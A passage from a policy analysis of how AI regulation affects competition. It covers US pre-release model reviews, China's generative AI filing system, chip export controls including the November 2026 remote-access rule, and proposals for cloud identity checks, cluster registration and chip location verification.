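The 30-day US review is in some ways harder on a developer than a formal license. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* notes that nobody has defined when the 30 days begin, what would justify an extension or what happens when they run out. It proposes letting the developer release the model once a fixed period ends. A developer can usually challenge the refusal of a formal license in court, but if it has agreed to a government request, there is no decision to challenge.

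Few critics object to the government having some power of this kind. The Center for American Progress concedes the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with clear and fair procedures.

### Who gains and who loses

The reviews directly burden the leading developers. A 30-day review followed by 13 days of access for trusted partners only, the length of GPT-5.6's limited release, would use up more than a third of a four-month lead if competitors didn't have to wait as well. Some of the review could overlap with tests that the developer would run anyway, but less so when officials want a nearly finished model. The limits on employees' access also hinder developers' own research, because they use their newest models in it.

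Developers behind the frontier avoid the burdens of review. An American company with a slightly weaker closed model can release it at once, and so can anyone who publishes open weights. Chinese developers benefit too. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source saying that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces," which Chinese companies don't care about. Judged only by its direct burdens, the framework should make the market less concentrated, though some of the share that leading companies lose may go abroad.

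This advantage disappears when a follower catches up, because its model is then state-of-the-art and has to go through a review that its competitors have already completed. Suppose the follower spends $30 million a month and has no older product to sell. If it knows that a review lasts at most a month, it needs $30 million in reserve. If the review might last three months, it needs $90 million, even if the wait ends up being short. An incumbent can cover its spending during the same possible delay from current sales.

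Secrecy makes this worse for companies without good access to officials. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the August meetings, and Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that this entrenches the biggest labs. The June order lets any developer ask whether its model is covered, which could help newcomers. But officials share their assessments only "as appropriate," and a start-up may not know what to prepare or whom to ask. The disadvantage is probably small for a company far below the threshold but serious for one close to it.

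Secrecy also prevents outsiders from proving regulatory capture or ruling it out. The order told officials to design the framework with AI developers, which let those developers influence it, but the public can't see what they asked for or whether the rules changed as a result. The little that is known suggests that capture did not occur, since Anthropic disputed the order against it and OpenAI complained about its own restriction.

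The exemption for open-weight models could even hurt the companies that publish them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry think customers might prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. This is plausible, because European websites similarly kept large vendors when a privacy law made them nervous. A bank's lawyers might treat a federal review as a certificate, and open-weight developers don't know whether they could get a review even if they asked. Nobody has yet shown that customers are switching for this reason.

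Early access can also change competition among customers. If only one of two competing security software companies is a trusted partner, it has two weeks to use the best available model to find flaws in its product, improve it and win contracts from the other. Cloud providers can benefit too. Amazon's Bedrock service was one of the ways to access GPT-5.6 during the limited release, so Amazon could offer a model that most of its competitors probably couldn't.

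Giving chosen partners early access has a good security reason. A model that can find unknown flaws is safer if defenders have time to fix them before attackers get the same model, and the June order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those it is meant to help. That reason justifies early access for all defenders of a given kind, but not a secret list. The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could secretly give one party's national committee early access before an election and deny it to the other's, or that the president could hold back one company's model while allowing the release of a competitor's in which his family has invested. The Center presents both as hypotheticals and offers no evidence that officials have done either.

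The 18-day shutdown also showed customers the risk of depending on a single model. Spencer Fane advises companies to consider contracts that require their vendors to have a substitute ready. If many companies follow this advice, smaller developers could win business as second suppliers. Large cloud companies that offer many developers' models could also benefit, because they make switching easy.

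### China's registration of public AI services

China's system began on August 15, 2023, when interim rules took effect from the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and six other agencies. The rules cover generative AI services available in mainland China that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes nearly every chatbot. Research, internal company use and running an open-weight model at home are exempt.

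China's filing procedure, *bei'an* ("putting on file"), is also a de facto license, because in practice a developer waits for the regulator to accept the filing before launching the service. The developer submits a safety assessment, information about its training data, its rules for labeling that data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The CAC's provincial office reviews the filing, and then the national office does. Officials also question the model themselves.

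The Chinese system has public pass marks, unlike the American framework. A technical standard from February 2024 set them, and a national standard with similar requirements followed in 2025.

| What the developer checks | Requirement in the 2024 standard |
|---|---|
| List of blocked keywords | At least 10,000 |
| Bank of test questions, covering 31 kinds of risk | At least 2,000 |
| Training data, in a sample of at least 4,000 items checked by hand | At least 96 percent acceptable |
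| Answers to a sample of at least 1,000 test questions | At least 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | Refuses at least 95 percent |
| Questions the model should answer | Refuses no more than 5 percent |

Much of China's review is political censorship. The first group of risks on its list is content that violates "core socialist values," which includes anything that might undermine the state. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, calls the result a government veto over AI products. It warns that American officials with the power to block a developer's revenue could demand concessions in the same way.

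China had approved 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. Small developers won approval from the start. The first group approved, in August 2023, included Baidu and ByteDance as well as the start-ups Zhipu, MiniMax and Baichuan, the last of which was less than five months old.

### Whether prior approval concentrates a market

The Chinese numbers are good evidence against the simple claim that prior approval leaves only a few companies in the market. Competition also stayed fierce. In May 2024 ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu cut prices sharply, with Alibaba reducing the price of one model by 97 percent and Baidu making two models free. Baichuan and 01.AI were among the start-ups that later stopped competing at the frontier, but both already had approved services, so the cost of training and the price war explain their withdrawal better than the registration rules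 do.

These figures count services, however, so one large company can appear several times, and a service with ten users counts as much as one with a hundred million. The CAC doesn't publish how many developers it rejected or how many never applied. Some products certainly disappeared, since Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store shortly before the rules took effect. Many of those apps relied on OpenAI's models. There is also no similar country without the rules to compare China with, so it is unclear whether China would have had even more developers without them.

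The rules also protected Chinese companies from foreign competition. A foreign developer has to satisfy Chinese censors before it can offer a chatbot in China, and Apple turned to Alibaba for help bringing its AI features to Chinese iPhones. This protection probably left more room for domestic start-ups, so a country that used the same procedure but admitted foreign models might end up with fewer developers of its own.

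China's experience applies only partly to the American reviews. A Chinese start-up can read the standard, run the tests itself and have a fair idea of whether it will pass. Its domestic competitors all have to wait too, so the delay doesn't shorten anyone's lead by much. American reviews delay only the leading developers, and newcomers can't look up the criteria. The American system could therefore be easier on small developers but still make it harder for them to become large.

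The Chinese rules do favor established developers in one respect. A company that trains its own model has to go through the full procedure, but one that builds an app on a model that has already passed review can usually complete a simpler registration with the regulator's local office. More than 400 apps and features had been registered this way by the end of 2025. The simpler registration makes it easier to sell AI products, but it also gives small companies a reason to become customers of Alibaba or Baidu rather than competitors.

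## Export licenses for AI chips and the companies they favor

The export law that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's models in June 2026 mostly governs physical goods. In AI, its main use since 2022 has been to keep advanced chips away from China. It also affects competition among cloud companies elsewhere, because in some countries a local company needs a license to import chips but its American competitor doesn't.

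### How a chip export license works

Whether a seller needs a license depends on the item, the destination and the end user. Most data-center AI chips fall under entry 3A090 of the American control list, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. The end user can trigger the requirement, for example if a buyer in Singapore has a parent company in Beijing. American rules still apply after the first sale, so a Malaysian company that resells an Nvidia server may need a license too.

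Officials handle each license application according to the review policy that applies to it. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the license unless they find a problem, while under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. Case-by-case review starts from neither presumption, which makes the outcome harder to predict. Under the rules, officials have 90 days to decide, not counting time spent waiting for certain checks or assurances.

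The rules sort chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The H100 is half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is the same for both. Multiplying speed by bit length stops a seller from getting under a limit by quoting the chip's speed at a higher precision.

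| Nvidia chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 624 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 (2022) | 1,979 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 (2024) | about 4,500 | about 36,000 | 334 |

The last column shows how many chips it takes to exceed the threshold in the November 2026 rule, a number that falls as chips get faster.

### From the first controls to the AI Diffusion Rule

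On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration announced controls that blocked Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, according to *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* (2022), a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The rule covered only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower connections to other chips.

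CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that regulators put too much weight on connection speed and underestimated how much developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. The October 2023 update dropped the connection-speed test, according to Access Partnership's *Biden Administration expands semiconductor export restrictions*.

Chinese companies could also rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* gives the example of iFlytek, a speech recognition company that rented access to A100s through third parties. The export rules generally didn't stop such rentals, because the Commerce Department didn't treat them as exports.

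In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing to most of the world. It put countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Japan and Britain, could import chips fairly freely. China and other countries under an American arms embargo remained almost completely shut out. Most other countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, got a quota of 790 million TPP each through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

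According to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), data-center operators from the United States and its close allies could apply to become "universal" validated end users, whose chips wouldn't count against any country's quota. A Malaysian company could become only a "national" validated end user, with a separate allowance for each country where it operated. Both kinds had to meet strict standards for cybersecurity, ownership, staff and supply chains.

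This would have given the largest cloud companies a big advantage. A universal operator could have put up to 7 percent of its total computing power in any one middle-tier country. If it had a million H100s, it could have put 70,000 in Malaysia, more than the country's whole quota. A Malaysian company without either status would have had to share that quota with every other ordinary buyer.

None of this affected the market. In May 2025, the Trump administration called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it wouldn't enforce it, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). In November 2026, the administration formally rescinded the rule, including its license requirement for exporting some closed models' weights.

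### The rule of November 19, 2026

The replacement is an interim final rule, which means it took effect before the public could comment. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that Commerce relied on the 2018 export control law to skip the usual notice. The agency accepts comments until January 19, 2027. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the agency's press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI since an executive order in September.)

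The rule created two license requirements, one for data centers that serve Chinese companies and one for chips going to five particular countries.

A seller needs the data-center license to ship advanced chips anywhere abroad if it knows that they will go into a data center that supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Companies with an ultimate parent there count too. The threshold covers only the computing power those customers get, so a data center with 10,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to ByteDance without triggering the license requirement, but not 800.

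Splitting the order between buildings doesn't avoid the license requirement if the buildings work as one system. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the 12 million TPP can be spread over "linked data centers," which share workloads and data over a network. Two linked sites that each rent 400 H100s to ByteDance would therefore need a license.

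The requirement can also apply long after the chips arrive. If a data center bought its H100s for local banks and later rents 800 of them to a Chinese company, the operator needs a license for the change of use. Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold when the rule appeared have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those on shopping and social media sites, is exempt if the companies report it.

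BIS has attached the license to the chips rather than declaring that renting out computing power is an export. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes this as materially narrowing the old exception for cloud services without entirely ending it.

The five-country license covers advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. Officials review applications case by case, and the commerce secretary can add countries.

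But the exporter doesn't need this license if the buyer or end user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. The exporter must file reports instead, monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exclusion doesn't cover the data-center license, so Amazon would need permission to rent 800 H100s in Malaysia to ByteDance, just as a Malaysian company would.

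A less noticed part of the rule affects companies that design chips. Factories such as TSMC's must presume that certain advanced chips are for AI data centers unless someone shows otherwise, and designers in countries subject to chip licensing have fewer ways to overcome that presumption. A start-up in Singapore could therefore find it harder to get its chip made than a competitor in California, even if the chip isn't meant for AI.

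### The security case for the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), gives the military rationale that rented American chips could train or run advanced models that help China's armed forces and intelligence services. It mentions weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, attacks on computer systems, theft of algorithms and disinformation. It calls the data-center license "a logical extension of existing controls."

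That argument is strong, because a Chinese company that can't buy 10,000 H100s but can rent them in Malaysia can train the same model. The provider can cut off the company's access, which it couldn't do if the company owned the chips, but the company keeps any model it has already trained.

*ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an estimate that rented computing makes up 23 percent of China's computing power in 2026, with about two-thirds of the rental demand going to Southeast Asia. That region would then provide about 15 percent of China's total.

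The 12 million TPP threshold is harder to explain as a limit on training. It equals about 758 H100s, which would need more than ten years to do 10²⁶ operations, the amount that would trigger the FRONTIER Act's duties, if they ran at 40 percent of their top speed on 16-bit numbers. OpenAI had access to more than 2,000 times as much computing power at the end of 2025. A low threshold makes more sense if officials also want to limit how many copies of a finished model a Chinese company can run, or to stop it from renting many small clusters from unconnected providers.

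The stated worry about the five countries is that buyers will pass the chips on to someone else. On November 24 the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-center company, and six related firms over the risk that they were diverting chips. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, one of the seven firms, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in the Malaysian state of Johor.

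### Two orders for chips in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company and an American hyperscaler each order 1,000 H100s for data centers in Johor. Both plan to serve Malaysian banks and hospitals.

| | Malaysian cloud company | US hyperscaler |
|---|---|---|
| License to bring the chips to Malaysia | Required | Not required if the exporter files its reports |
| What officials examine beforehand | Ownership, customers and planned use, case by case | Nothing |
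| Wait for permission | Up to 90 days, not counting time when the clock stops | None |
| License to rent 800 of the chips to ByteDance | Required | Required |

Suppose each order costs $30 million and the chips would earn $1.5 million a month after running costs. If newer chips will make them obsolete on the same date even if they arrive late, a three-month wait costs the Malaysian company $4.5 million, or 15 percent of the purchase price. A refusal would cost more, because the company usually has to commit to a building and a power supply before it gets the chips. Given this risk, its bank may charge more interest or refuse to lend until the license arrives.

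The exclusion depends on nationality rather than size, so a small American cloud company qualifies while a large Japanese one with excellent security doesn't. But the American companies that can afford to build data centers in Malaysia are mostly large.

Officials have a reason to treat American companies differently, since American courts can more easily punish them if chips disappear. But thieves could steal chips from an American company's building in Johor as well as from a foreign company's. An exclusion for any operator that passes a security audit would fit the stated purpose better. Singapore's government is already in talks with Washington about "trusted access" for legitimate companies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026).

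The Malaysian company has two ways around its disadvantage. It could sell itself to an American buyer, since the rule depends on a company's ultimate parent. It could also stop buying chips and rent its building to the hyperscaler, which can bring in its own chips without a license. This is called colocation, and Garcia Herrero estimates that 84 percent of data centers in Southeast Asia are already colocation sites. Building owners may therefore do well under the rule while the local cloud companies inside those buildings shrink.

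### Effects on cloud competition

Suppose three American companies each have 20 percent of a country's cloud market and eight other companies have 5 percent each. The HHI is 3 × 400 + 8 × 25 = 1,400, so the market is moderately concentrated. If each of the smaller companies then loses half its business to the three leaders, the leaders have about 26.7 percent each and the smaller companies have 2.5 percent each. The HHI rises to about 2,183, which makes the market highly concentrated even though all eleven companies are still in it.

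Nobody has published market shares that could confirm such a shift, and the rule is too new for the shift to have gone far. The early evidence is about investment. Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that bankers had put about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers on hold by November 13. The rule had not yet come out, so the pause was partly a reaction to the smuggling investigations or to the expectation of new controls.

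Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, quotes a property consultant in Johor who says capital has become "more selective" but hasn't left. A former manager of a Malaysian data-center project estimated that up to half of the region's signed future capacity may never be built. But he also said operators may have reserved far more electricity than they needed to lock in the price, so some of that capacity may have been speculative from the start. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) adds that the industry already faced doubts about its financing and returns.

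Lower investment doesn't necessarily make the market more concentrated. Much of the lost business would come from Chinese tenants, whose access the rule is meant to restrict. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of the live data-center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants, or as much as 63 percent if every unknown tenant is Chinese. Two operators with close ties to ByteDance, Bridge and DayOne, hold 35 percent of the capacity of the region's ten largest. If they shrink, the market loses competitors as a fairly direct result of the security policy, whereas losing a Malaysian company that serves only local banks because its license takes too long would be a side effect.

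The market will become more concentrated if American hyperscalers take over the space that Chinese tenants leave, which Garcia Herrero lists as a sign to watch. Comparing Malaysia with the Philippines, which isn't one of the five countries, could help show whether the rule is responsible. If local cloud companies lose share to American ones in Malaysia but not in the Philippines, the license is a likely cause. The comparison would be imperfect because some customers may move from one country to the other.

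Garcia Herrero expects the outcome for Southeast Asia's data centers to depend on talks between the United States and China, whose trade truce ends on January 10, 2027. A hyperscaler can wait because it has data centers in dozens of other places, but a company whose only site is in Johor has to plan for both a strict rule and no rule.

### Chip sellers and Chinese suppliers

Chip controls reduced Nvidia's sales, just as controls on satellites and encryption hurt the leading American exporters of those products. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a license to export the H20, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to meet earlier limits on exports to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on inventory and orders it could no longer use.

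A license requirement for exports to Malaysia may cost Nvidia much less. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, the chips a Malaysian company can't import will go to another buyer, quite possibly an American hyperscaler that needs no license. The controls would then move chips from small cloud companies to large ones without reducing Nvidia's revenue. If chips become plentiful, however, Nvidia will lose the sale.

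The main beneficiaries of the controls on China may be Chinese chip designers. Huawei's customers might prefer Nvidia's chips, but if they can't get them, they have to buy from Huawei or another local company. Those sales give local suppliers money and experience that help them improve. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, well beyond what the controls were supposed to allow, as CSIS notes in *Where the Chips Fall*.

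For now, Chinese suppliers can't fill the gap. By Garcia Herrero's figures, Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 perform about 55 to 75 percent below the H100, so replacing one H100 would take roughly two to four of them. AI chips also have to share SMIC's limited factory capacity with chips for phones and cars. The controls have probably given Chinese designers a protected market before they could fully supply it.

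Export controls could make the chip market look more competitive in worldwide statistics while leaving each customer with less choice. Suppose the world has two regions of equal size, and Nvidia has 80 percent of the market in each and Huawei has 20 percent. The HHI is 6,800, both worldwide and within each region. If export controls then leave Nvidia with all of one region and Huawei with all of the other, each company has half of the world market and the worldwide HHI falls to 5,000. But the HHI within each region rises to 10,000, because every customer now faces a monopoly.

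Controls on Chinese developers also affect people elsewhere who run models on their own machines, because many of the best open-weight models come from China. With fewer chips for training, Chinese developers may publish weaker models or publish them later, which would put less pressure on American developers to lower their prices. But a developer without enough chips to serve its users has a good reason to publish the weights and let others pay to run the model. Chinese developers have also had to learn to train models with less computing power, and anyone can copy the methods they publish.

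### Lobbying for and against the controls

Nvidia, which dominates the chip market, has pushed for looser controls. NPR reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump to ease restrictions on sales to China. In July 2025, days after Huang met Trump, Nvidia said the government had agreed to license the H20. In January 2026 the Commerce Department adopted case-by-case review for the H200, which is much faster than the H20 and has the same total processing performance as the H100 but more memory.

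The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that H200 sales increase China's ability to develop frontier models. Nvidia's lobbying could be a case of capture if that harm outweighs the benefits of the sales and the lobbying changed the decision to allow them. But the administration had its own reasons for allowing sales, including a promised share of the revenue.

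Huang resigned in the week before the government announced the November rule. NPR notes that the administration had resisted new restrictions on foreign access to AI technology. The timing alone doesn't show that his departure caused the change, since Congress had been working on the same problem for most of the year.

Cloud companies have different interests from Nvidia. In 2025 Microsoft publicly supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip sellers offer scarce chips to American customers before exporting them to China and certain other countries, and Amazon's cloud division reportedly supported it too. Nvidia opposed the bill, and Congress left it out of that year's final defense bill. The two companies' support is some of the better evidence that large cloud companies wanted an export rule that would also have helped them get chips.

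There is no similar public evidence about the November rule's exclusion for American companies. The agencies wrote the rule without first taking public comments, so outsiders can't compare an earlier draft with what companies asked for. The comments due in January may show who wants to keep the exclusion and who wants to extend it to foreign companies, but not who suggested it.

### Bills in Congress

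The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would make it harder for any administration to approve chip sales to China. Republican Jim Banks introduced it in April with Elizabeth Warren and four other senators from both parties. The bill would cancel existing licenses for covered chips, and officials would have to reject new applications within one business day until two weeks after they sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. After that, they would have to give two congressional committees at least 30 days' notice before approving a license.

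The bill covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, along with some slower ones, and puts those at 21,000 or more in a separate "restricted" class. The H100 and H200, at 15,832, fall between the two limits, while the B200 is well above both. The direct cost would fall on Nvidia and AMD, since the license requirement covers only buyers that are located, or have a parent company, in China or another country of concern. The bill leaves out chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centers, which should spare most gaming cards that people use to run models at home.

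The bill would require officials to certify that each sale wouldn't reduce the supply of chips to American buyers, which would give those buyers a kind of priority. It also creates a category of "trusted United States persons." Any privileges of that status would go to American companies and not to foreign cloud companies with equally good security.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS direct power over foreigners' use of controlled chips through the cloud, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The House passed it on January 12, 2026. The Senate version has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, but the Senate had not passed it when the November rule came out.

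The act would close a gap in that rule. A chip that goes from Nvidia to a data center in Texas is never exported, so the data-center license apparently doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting it. Covering such rentals would remove an advantage that U.S. data centers now have over foreign ones. But cloud providers would have to check their foreign customers more carefully, which would cost small providers more per customer than it would cost Amazon or Microsoft.

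Some of these measures could pass as part of the annual defense bill. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reported on November 18 that lawmakers were pushing to add several export-control measures to the bill. Congress passes a defense bill every year, so a chip provision attached to it is much more likely to pass than one that needs its own vote. The provision also gets less separate debate, so a company can more easily have an exemption added or the whole provision removed without much public attention.

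## Domestic controls on owning and renting AI chips

Inside the United States, anyone can generally buy an AI chip without a license. Export rules apply only when the chip, or in some cases its use, leaves the country. Several proposals would track or limit chips wherever they are. Some would affect only companies that rent thousands of chips, but the strictest could cover an office with three powerful desktop computers.

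### Why regulators favor compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for regulating AI through its hardware. Large AI projects are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning a seller can keep them from a buyer, while anyone can copy an algorithm or a published model. Computing power is quantifiable, so a law can set a numerical limit. Finally, very few companies supply the chips, so officials can reach nearly the whole industry through them.

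Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, and they did not all agree on which controls would be desirable. They warn that poorly designed controls could threaten personal privacy, leak companies' secrets and concentrate power. They advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone, use these controls only for dangers that have to be stopped in advance, and review the limits regularly.

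They also concede that some dangerous models may need little compute, and that better algorithms reduce how much a given capability requires. This makes their own advice about small-scale computing harder to follow, because if a modest cluster could one day train a dangerous model, officials would have a security reason to regulate modest clusters.

The main proposals, from lightest to heaviest, are:

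| Control | What it records or blocks | Who applies it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Records who rents computing power, and reports some large training runs | Cloud providers | US rule proposed in 2024, apparently never finalized |
| Registration of large clusters | Records the owner, location and size | A government or international agency | US reporting duty revoked in January 2025 |
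| Location checks | Record where exported chips are | Chip sellers and owners, for the Commerce Department | Language in the annual defense bill |
| Usage limits built into chips | Block a chip from starting or from doing certain work | Software or circuits in the chip | Proposals only |
| Ownership caps | Block anyone from keeping more than a set amount outside monitored sites | Governments under a treaty | Draft by a research institute |

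### Identity checks on cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud companies. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, American providers and their foreign resellers would have to run customer identification programs, much as firms in some other industries already do. The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* also covers the use of cloud services to train large AI models. It was still a proposal in March 2025 and has apparently gone no further.

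The best reason for such a rule is that a cloud provider may be the only company able to notice a dangerous customer. A hacker or a foreign military can rent chips without receiving a shipment, so customs officers have nothing to inspect. Reliable records would also help investigators find out who was responsible for an attack.

*U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that both the Biden and Trump administrations let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware in American data centers. Under a know-your-customer rule, officials would learn how much those companies rent, but Congress or the Commerce Department would still have to decide whether to allow the rentals.

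The Cloud Security Act, a milder bill from June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Since reporting is voluntary, a small provider could avoid most of the cost. But the bill would leave the provider to judge which customers look suspicious.

The November 2026 export rule already creates a limited need for identity checks abroad. A data center operator in Malaysia, for example, has to know which of its customers are Chinese to determine whether it needs a license.

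### Cloud providers as gatekeepers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much larger role for cloud providers. They would record how much computing power each large customer used, verify who the customer was and what kind of work it was doing, and restrict customers that broke the rules. For example, they could refuse to run an unlicensed model. The proposal covers both American and foreign customers that use enough computing power to work at the frontier.

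Most of this is technically feasible. Providers already have billing records and basic data on how their chips are running, which probably show whether a customer is training a model or answering users' requests. They can also estimate the size of a training run:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of top speed used × seconds

A customer that runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, each at 40 percent of its peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, performs about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Providers can't check finer details, such as the training data, without access to the customer's code and data.

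Some of the largest cloud providers compete with their customers. Google rents chips to Anthropic and sells its own Gemini models. If Google can see that Anthropic has begun a training run three times as large as its last one, it can guess when a stronger model will appear and bring forward its own release. Google can already learn some of this from Anthropic's bills. A verification duty would require it to look more closely and keep the results, and an enforcement duty would let it cut off a competitor and say the law required it.

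A provider might refuse customers even if it doesn't want to hurt a competitor. Suppose it faces a $100 million fine for serving a customer that broke the rules, and thinks there is a 1 percent chance of this for any customer it doesn't know well. The expected fine is $1 million per customer, so the provider would still serve one that brings in $200 million of profit but would turn away a start-up that brings in $500,000. Banks have behaved this way under anti-money-laundering rules, which Heim and colleagues use as a precedent. Some closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer companies because the checks cost more than the accounts earned.

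Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the market for large-scale compute already raises antitrust concerns, but they expect their proposal to have little effect on competition. It would apply only to the largest providers and to customers whose projects cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. This narrow scope protects ordinary cloud customers but does much less for competition at the frontier, because the few customers it covers are the ones that could take business from Google, Amazon or Microsoft.

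The proposal also tries to stop integrated companies from exempting themselves. An AI company's use of its own chips would count the same way as a customer's. That would put Google's models under the same rules as Anthropic's, but Google would still be checking both itself and Anthropic.

Large customers have some protection against being refused chips. Anthropic rents from both Google and Amazon, and either would lose a lot of revenue by refusing it. Developers can also rent from companies such as CoreWeave that don't sell frontier models. A newcomer that relies on one provider's discounted chips and specialized software would find a refusal much harder to survive, especially if it had no right to an explanation or an appeal.

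### Registration of large clusters

The United States briefly had a form of registration for large clusters. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told companies to report the location and total computing power of any large AI computing cluster. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, the order covered clusters in one data center that had very fast internal connections and could perform 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about the speed of 50,000 H100s doing 8-bit operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

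A register helps officials check what companies tell them. If a developer reports one training run but owns enough chips for five, an inspector knows to ask what the other chips are used for. Without a register, officials might not know those chips exist. Sastry and colleagues also discuss an international register, which could help two rival governments check that neither was secretly building a large cluster.

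A cluster large enough to be reported under the Biden order would have contained chips worth more than a billion dollars. Reporting it would have cost almost nothing by comparison and would hardly have changed who could enter the market. A register of small clusters would cost each owner more relative to the hardware and would reveal much more about ordinary people and businesses. A law firm, for example, might not want a government database to show that it had bought equipment for analyzing confidential files in its own office.

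A list of every developer's chips would also be valuable to competitors, because it shows who is about to expand and who has fallen behind. Sastry and colleagues warn that this kind of information could leak. A leak would do the most damage to a newcomer whose plans the market leaders didn't yet know.

### Location checks

The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, is meant to find chips that smugglers have taken to China. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, argues that the United States does not know where its most advanced chips go after export. A license that names a data center in Singapore does little if nobody can confirm the chips are still there.

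One way to check a chip's location is to time how long it takes to answer a signal. A trusted server contacts the chip, which sends a reply that only it could have produced. Signals in fiber-optic cable travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less puts the chip at most about 1,000 kilometers away. If the server is in Singapore, a reply that fast means the chip is not in mainland China. A slow reply doesn't prove smuggling, since the network may be busy.

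The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and he is a cosponsor of the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100 chips. Together this is fairly good evidence that the technology works on some chips, but it doesn't show how reliable it would be on millions of them.

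The bill has become milder. The original Senate text, published by the U.S. Congress, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered product. Representative Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), proposed in June, would have the department study the options first and issue a final rule within a year. Companies might be able to use inspections or signed statements instead of signals from the chip. The department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user.

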